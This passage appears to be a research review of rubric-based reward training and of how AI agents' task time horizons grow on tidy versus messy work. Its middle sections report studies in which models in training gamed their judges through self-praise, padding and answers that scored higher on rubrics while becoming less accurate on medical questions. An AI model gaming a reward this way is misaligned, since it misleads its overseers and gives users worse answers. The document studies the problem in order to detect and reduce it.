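| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why profit fell | 4 | Yes | No |
| Compares profit with the previous quarter | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a table of figures | 2 | No | Yes |
| Opens with a short summary | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **6/10 = 0.6** | **6/10 = 0.6** |

As before, the software then compares the rewards for all the drafts and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In this case it would treat the two drafts as equally good, although only draft A explains why profit fell.

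Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested the method on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers of the model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights. For comparison, the team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10.

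The best rubric method beat the simple rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria from physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result shows some transfer to tasks that have no rubric.

The best method did not add up weights. It showed the judge the rubric and asked for one overall rating. A smaller experiment on HealthBench helps to show where the gains came from:

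| What the judge saw when rating an answer | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by almost 8 points, and turning it into a rubric added about 4 more. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains. The exact weights mattered little, since removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional did not lower the score in another test.

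### Results from 2026

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) used rubrics written by human experts. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 requests for work such as business writing and scheduling. They also report results for a much larger model, GLM 4.6, trained as an agent handling customer support in a simulated company called CoreCraft.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
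|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | New requests of the same kind (criteria met) | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| | AdvancedIF, complex instructions | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| | MultiChallenge, long conversations | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| GLM 4.6 | New CoreCraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| | τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| | Toolathlon, long tasks with many tools | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gain on Toolathlon is especially useful evidence because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little in common with customer support. But Surge AI, the company behind the study, sells expert training data, and the Qwen3-4B results come from a single training run. Many criteria for such work are also fairly concrete, such as whether an agent found the right order, so success on them is weaker evidence about matters of taste.

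Instead of using rubrics, *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended training data into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. Across seven open-ended benchmarks, training on these questions beat training on human preferences by an average of 2.6 points for one model and 3.29 for another. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites work in which combining program-checked rewards for some questions with rubric rewards for others worked better than using either alone.

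All these training experiments used models with downloadable weights, and most of the models were small. Outsiders don't know how much of the training of models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 uses rubrics.

### Judges that give credit too easily

A test suite makes the same mistakes however persuasive the code looks, but a judge model can accept an answer that only seems to meet a criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained the same model with a weaker and a stronger judge, then had three leading models recheck the answers. At regular intervals they took the criteria for which the training judge had just started giving credit, and calculated the share that all three models rejected:

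| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In a quarterly report, they might look like this:

- The criterion requires the cause and the size of the fall in profit, and the judge accepts a draft that gives only the cause.
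- The draft mentions rising costs, and the judge assumes that it blames them for the fall.
- The criterion concerns profit, and the judge accepts a passage about revenue.

Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both in training and for their main HealthBench results. Some of their HealthBench gains may therefore come from answers that GPT-4o-mini overrated. Their GPQA gains are more reliable because those questions have an answer key.

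Yang and colleagues tracked the same problem through a training run on medical questions. According to GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, the model kept improving until it met 72% of the weighted criteria on a hard version of HealthBench. According to Claude Sonnet 4.6, it peaked at 31.2% about 240 steps into the 600-step run and then declined. A fixed difference in strictness can't explain scores that move in opposite directions. Developers could train with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the better judge, but it costs 20 times as much.

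The team's less compute-intensive remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't rely on the same shortcut every time. On science questions, this raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. But without the remedy, the model had reached a peak of 67.5% earlier in the run. Stopping there would have helped more, though finding the peak requires a measure of quality other than the training judge.

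### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers from before and after medical training that used the stronger judge. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

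About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or bore a reader. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this correlation does not prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. In that study, medical training raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether an answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

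A reminder to drink water can earn as much credit as a correct decision about urgency, and it is far easier to produce. To fix this, the team groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids certain serious faults. If the first two criteria in the quarterly report example formed one group and the last two another, draft A would keep its reward of 0.6, while draft B's would drop to 0.4. In the medical experiment, this change raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

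The damage varied by field. When two judge models compared answers without a rubric, both usually picked the untrained model in medicine, but in creative and other writing they picked the trained model at least 98% of the time. Writing is also hard for a program to grade, so the lack of an automatic check doesn't by itself make this kind of training fail. However, no human readers took part, and the judges may simply favor the kind of writing the trained model produces.

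### Length, self-praise and disagreement with experts

Judges can also reward features that have nothing to do with quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added biases to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to exploit the bias, and its score without the bonus stalled or fell. One small model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise.

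In the other two set-ups, the model never exploited the bias. The team suspects that the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the model to discover in the time available. The artificial bonus was large, so while the experiment shows how a bias can spread, it doesn't show how strong natural biases are.

Length has a large effect on HealthBench scores. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) therefore adjusts them with this formula:

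adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000)

Length is measured in characters, and c is 0.0000784 on the hard version of HealthBench. An answer of 4,000 characters loses about 16 points out of 100. After the adjustment, the medical model KMed-31B scores 25.25 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41.21. KMed's answers average about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700, which implies that KMed was slightly ahead before the adjustment, at roughly 42 to 39.

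Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In one *Autorubric* (2026) experiment, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while the average answer became a third shorter. The gain is modest for such a small sample, and the team reported the best of ten checkpoints. Padding may have helped less here because the rubrics accompanied detailed instructions and had only about seven criteria each.

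Physicians often disagree with one another too. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, with physicians on 29,511 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with individual physicians was 0.698, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.672. A good judge model can therefore be about as reliable as a single expert on ordinary answers.

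Training tests a judge more harshly than ordinary grading does, because it repeatedly reinforces whichever answers the judge overrates. Suppose a judge is wrong about only 5% of answers, and every error overrates an answer that ends with a confident summary. If training rewards the model for these summaries, nearly all its answers may soon end with one, and the judge's error rate will then be far above 5%.

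### Separating training from feedback at work

Comparing bugs that come with tests with quarterly reports can't show whether the tests help more in training or on the job. An experiment would have to vary the two separately. The success rates in this table are invented to show what each explanation predicts:

| Model trained on similar tasks? | Tests available on the job? | If training matters most | If runtime feedback matters most |
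|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 80% |
| Yes | No | 75% | 45% |
| No | Yes | 45% | 75% |
| No | No | 40% | 40% |

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran part of such an experiment. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each and varied both the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies got their rewards from a program that checked the final answer. Others got them from a reward model, which has learned from human preferences to give a whole answer a single score.

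| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Maths problems, program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

The open-ended results support the training explanation. The model that practised on checkable maths scored 15 points lower than the copy that practised on chat requests. More checkable practice may not close the gap, since another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 65.0.

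The maths results fit Wei's law less well. A model trained on chat requests, with no program to check its answers, did almost as well at maths as one trained on maths problems. Yin and colleagues suggest the reward model may itself detect correct reasoning. Training on maths also produced about 70% of the best gain on open-ended requests, though some of that may only come from a raw model learning to answer requests at all.

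The study did not vary runtime feedback, because each model wrote one answer. SpecBench did vary it by adding visible tests, but on models that were already trained. None of these studies tested all four combinations.

A full experiment would also have to control whether the model could run tests during training. An agent that always had tests may have learned to depend on them, so removing them after training would hurt it more than it would hurt an agent that had practised without them. Researchers outside the AI companies could try this with small models. Each of Yin and colleagues' 4B training runs took about three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, although training agents on long tasks would take much more computing time.

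## Whether the gap shrinks from one model generation to the next

If agents do worse on messy work partly because developers couldn't train them on it, methods such as rubric training may narrow the gap in newer models. Checking this would require testing several generations of models on the same tidy and messy tasks with the same grading, and few researchers have come close to doing that.

### What the cases show over time

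| Comparison | Models and dates | At the start | At the end | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidier and messier METR tasks under an hour | January 2023 to May 2025 | Lower success on messier tasks | Similar gap, after both rose about 40 points | Fairly weak: about 26 tasks per group |
| Easily checked software projects and METR's suite | Greenblatt's estimates up to April 2026 | Horizons 4 times as long, by his earlier guess | 20 times as long | Weak: one person's informal estimates |
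| Passing tests and satisfying maintainers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | Average gap of 24 points over the period | Gap growing by 9.6 points a year | Weak for the trend: five models, standard error of 5.5 |
| Tasks with missing information, questions allowed (HiL-Bench) | Claude Opus 4.6 to Muse Wonder, 2026 | At most 40% of tasks solved | Leaderboard score of about 80 | Weak: the two scores may not measure the same thing |
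| Forecasting bots and professionals | Spring 2025 to summer 2026 | Bots 20 points behind | 0.26 points behind | Strong, but only for bots against people |
| Freelance projects | Manus to Claude Fable 5.2, October 2025 to November 2026 | 2.5% acceptable | 41.3% acceptable | Strong for the rise, though agents also got better tools and budgets |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | March to October 2026 | 23% completed | 46% completed | Moderate: researchers choose which tasks to delegate |

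The freelance and OpenAI results show rapid progress on messy work, but they include no matching tasks with clear feedback, so the gap could have shrunk or grown. The forecasting result compares bots with people, and neither can check their forecasts. The June 2026 study of 25 task properties has no row in the table because it covered only one group of models.

### Percentage points and odds

Suppose agents' success rate rises from 55% to 95% on tidy tasks and from 15% to 55% on messy ones. Both rise by 40 percentage points, so the gap stays the same. But the odds of success, meaning successes per failure, grow about 15-fold on tidy tasks (from 1.2 to 19) and only 7-fold on messy ones (from 0.18 to 1.2). With the average slope in METR's formula, the time horizon would become about 24 times as long for tidy tasks and 9 times as long for messy ones.

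A manager who wants to know how many of 100 messy jobs an agent will finish needs the success rate as a percentage. Odds and time horizons are better for comparing rates of progress, because percentages have little room to move near 0% and 100%.

This limit can make a constant gap appear to widen and then narrow. In a hypothetical example, the horizon on messy tasks is always one-sixteenth as long as the horizon on tidy ones, and both double every four months. Researchers test each new model on the same tasks, which are all the same length.

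| Month | Success on tidy tasks | Success on messy tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 1% | 7 points |
| 16 | 50% | 8% | 42 points |
| 24 | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| 32 | 92% | 50% | 42 points |
| 48 | 99% | 92% | 7 points |

Messy work appears to fall behind if only the first two years are considered, and to catch up if only the last two are. Between months 16 and 32, success rises by 42 points on both kinds of task. METR's comparison of tidier and messier tasks looked much like this, so it is compatible with time horizons growing equally fast on both.

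When success rates are near zero, large improvements in ability barely raise them. In the first eight months of the example, the horizon on messy tasks quadruples, but success on them rises only from 1% to about 3%. Average scores on Epoch AI's office tasks have risen, but no model has yet completed one to the employee standard, so the success rate is still zero if only fully acceptable work counts.

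The highest possible score on tidy tasks can also be below 100% if the tests reject some correct solutions, as they do on SWE-bench Verified. Once agents reach that score, every improvement on messy tasks shrinks the measured gap, even if agents are improving just as fast on tidy ones.

### A constant lag or a slower rate

With a constant lag, agents reach each level of ability on messy tasks a fixed number of months after they reach it on tidy ones. If their ability improves more slowly on messy tasks than on tidy ones, the delay keeps growing.

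Suppose agents have a 40-hour horizon on tidy tasks, which doubles every four months, and a 2-hour horizon on messy tasks. The messy horizon has to double 4.3 times to reach 40 hours. How long this takes depends on its own doubling time:

| Doubling time on messy tasks | Time until the messy horizon is 40 hours | How many times longer the tidy horizon is by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 months | 9 |
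| 4 months | 17 months | 20 |
| 8 months | 35 months | 400 |

If the time horizons for clean and messy tasks both keep doubling every four months, a 20-fold gap means that the messy horizon trails the clean one by less than a year and a half. If the messy horizon doubles only every eight months, the delay is twice as long and keeps growing. Even if it doubles every three months while the clean horizon still takes four, it would need more than four years to catch up.

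These possibilities are hard to tell apart at first. After six months, the messy horizon would be 5.7 hours at the equal rate and 3.4 hours at the slower one, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in estimates for individual models. Cotra noted that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The calculation also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, but Fithian found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks taking 2 minutes. If messy work follows the same pattern, an agent with a horizon of only a few minutes on such work could seem to catch up quickly and then slow down.

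### METR's comparison across domains

METR's July 2025 post is the broadest attempt to compare both the levels and growth rates of time horizons across domains. METR used published scores from nine benchmarks rather than running new experiments on agents. It estimated how long people would need for the tasks and fitted its usual curve. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed the curve had a slope of 0.6.

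| Domain | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time | Feedback during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions and contest mathematics | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | None on whether an answer is right |
| Software and programming contests | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | Error messages and test results, where agents can run code |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | The agent sees the result of each action |
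| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months | Immediate, but a mistake can be permanent |

Time horizons don't follow the amount of feedback a model gets during a task. They were long on science questions, which give a model no sign of whether it is right, and short on computer use, where the agent could see what happened after each click. METR did not supply these descriptions of feedback.

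Seeing a mistake doesn't help much if the agent can't control the mouse well enough to fix it. The paper introducing OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. METR cautions that this may not explain poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen. The OSWorld tasks are also very short. People took a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded 73% of the time, while the best systems in spring 2025 scored a little over 40%, according to Epoch AI.

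Computer use is the clearest example of a constant lag. METR put it about two years behind software and reasoning, with a similar doubling time. This fits the size of the gap, since a factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which take 21 to 27 months at four months each. Driving most clearly shows a slower rate, improving by only about 0.6 doublings a year, though METR had to use a different method for it.

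Other work can't be placed on this scale. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't significantly predict whether o1 would succeed. In video understanding, video length had little effect on success. METR advises against calculating a horizon when length or price predicts difficulty this poorly. On the Remote Labor Index, agents also did about as well on long projects as on short ones, so its results can't be converted into a lag in months.

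All of METR's data except the driving data came from benchmarks, which are nearly always cheap to run and score. METR therefore couldn't tell whether agents lag by a constant factor on real work or improve more slowly on it. It also had too few domains with short time horizons to tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

### Current time horizons

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged suite. The table also includes the later estimate for Opus 4.6.

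| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

On the new suite, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 is still 196 days. In January, Cotra's median prediction for the end of 2026 was a 24-hour horizon. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated to have a horizon half that long.

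The choice of tasks affects these rates. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR attributes the difference between the two suites partly to the new tasks having a slightly different range of difficulty. If replacing some software tasks with others can change the doubling time this much, a similar difference between tidy and messy work could come from the choice of tasks.

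Errors in the human completion times affect the time horizons more than their growth rates. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when ErnestScribbler counted failed human attempts. METR had timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because too few tasks in its task suite were hard enough to tell the strongest models apart.

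The longer tasks in METR's November update are meant to help with this. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless describe the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

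### Messy work may follow at a steady distance

The best evidence that performance on messy work trails performance on tidy work by a constant lag comes from METR's split of its tasks by messiness and its results for computer use. OpenAI's figures for research tasks also support this. Between March and October, the odds of success grew 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold on those of four to eight hours. Using METR's average slope, this implies a doubling time of 3.3 to 4 months, close to the recent rate on METR's tasks.

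A constant lag doesn't explain the slow progress in driving, and it doesn't easily explain the freelance results either. At one doubling every 3.6 months, METR's formula predicts that the odds of success on a fixed set of tasks grow about 9-fold in 13 months. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds grew 27-fold, although better tools and larger budgets account for some of that.

The lag would also have to differ greatly between kinds of work. Epoch AI cites an analysis in which chess programs of the early 1990s would already have had horizons of hours or days, decades before AI systems reached such horizons in software. The lag for computer use is therefore weak evidence about the lag for managing people or choosing research questions.

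### Easily checked work may be pulling away

Progress on METR's mostly tidy tasks has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If progress on messy tasks has not also sped up, the gap is widening. Greenblatt's higher estimate for easily checked projects is consistent with that possibility, as is the growing difference between test scores and maintainers' verdicts, but neither is strong evidence for it.

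Extra training on checkable tasks did not immediately produce the jump that some people expected. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because companies could easily apply it to programming. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of two to four hours, depending on the version of METR's suite.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues most forcefully that the gap is widening. He compares companies' data on their own use of AI with time horizons on METR's scale, which he estimates from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart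 predict.

Naam also gives a ratio of 133 for OpenAI, but this compares the company's internal figure with the 26.7-hour horizon estimated for the leading model on 1 September. The ratio of 33 is fairer because it compares matching models. Both ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

The choice of 80% has a large effect on the trend. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check, if 3 and 6 hours stand for the two groups of tasks and a separate curve is fitted to each month:

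| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of about 3 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of about 6 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The same four success rates imply a 50% horizon that doubles every five months and an 80% horizon that hardly grows. The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the success rates because they are for tasks much shorter than those in the data. If the last success rate were 33% instead of 35%, the October 80% horizon would be 25 minutes. Still, the figures show how Naam could find a widening gap even though the gap between 50% horizons is nearly steady.

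Naam discusses the objection that impossible tasks could explain why the 80% horizon is so short. Employees may give an agent work that it can't complete because it lacks access to a file or the request makes no sense. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, so part of the 33-fold ratio may come from this difference.

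A widening gap is also hard to reconcile with the fast progress on freelance projects, and it does not explain why forecasting bots caught up with professionals without getting more feedback.

### Training may close the gap for one kind of work at a time

A third possibility is that agents stay weak at a kind of work until developers find a way to train on it, then improve quickly. The best evidence comes from controlled experiments, such as those that trained GLM 4.6 on customer support and small models on chat requests.

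The rapid gains on HiL-Bench and the Remote Labor Index look like what such training would produce, but companies rarely disclose what they train on. Models have also improved on METR's test of designing AI evaluations, which could likewise come from training on similar work or from general progress. Newsroom America reported that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, so a design may be able to clear the bar without being useful.

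This explanation is easy to fit to any result after the fact. If agents improve quickly at a kind of work, its defenders can say that developers trained on it, and if agents don't, they can say that the training hasn't started. To test the explanation, researchers would need to know when training on each kind of work began and whether progress sped up afterwards.

Driving shows that making something a training target isn't always enough. Tesla has worked on self-driving for years with a huge amount of data, but progress was slower than in any other domain METR examined. Software design is a less clear exception. Companies train heavily on code, yet maintainers still reject much AI-written code, perhaps because the training rewards passing tests more than writing maintainable code.

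### How replacing benchmarks distorts the record

Researchers tend to replace a benchmark once models solve most of it. Suppose they do so whenever the best score reaches 80%, and choose new tasks on which the same model scores 30%. The best score will always be between 30% and 80%, however much agents improve. A reader who sees only the current score could conclude that agents have not improved for years.

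Benchmarks tend to exclude messy work that agents have already mastered, which makes the remaining gap look more permanent than it is. Cognition, for example, replaced FrontierCode with a harder version, and both Epoch AI's office tasks and the Remote Labor Index left out work that AI could already do.

The choice of benchmarks can also make progress look too fast. METR suggested in its July 2025 post that people may choose benchmarks in domains where they expect progress within months of publication. Tasks on which agents aren't improving may never get a benchmark, because every model would score close to zero.

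Researchers could reduce both problems by running every new model on old tasks and, when a benchmark changes, testing a few models on both versions. For messy work, they would also have to keep examples of graded work and have new graders rescore them to check that standards haven't changed. This is expensive, and according to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.
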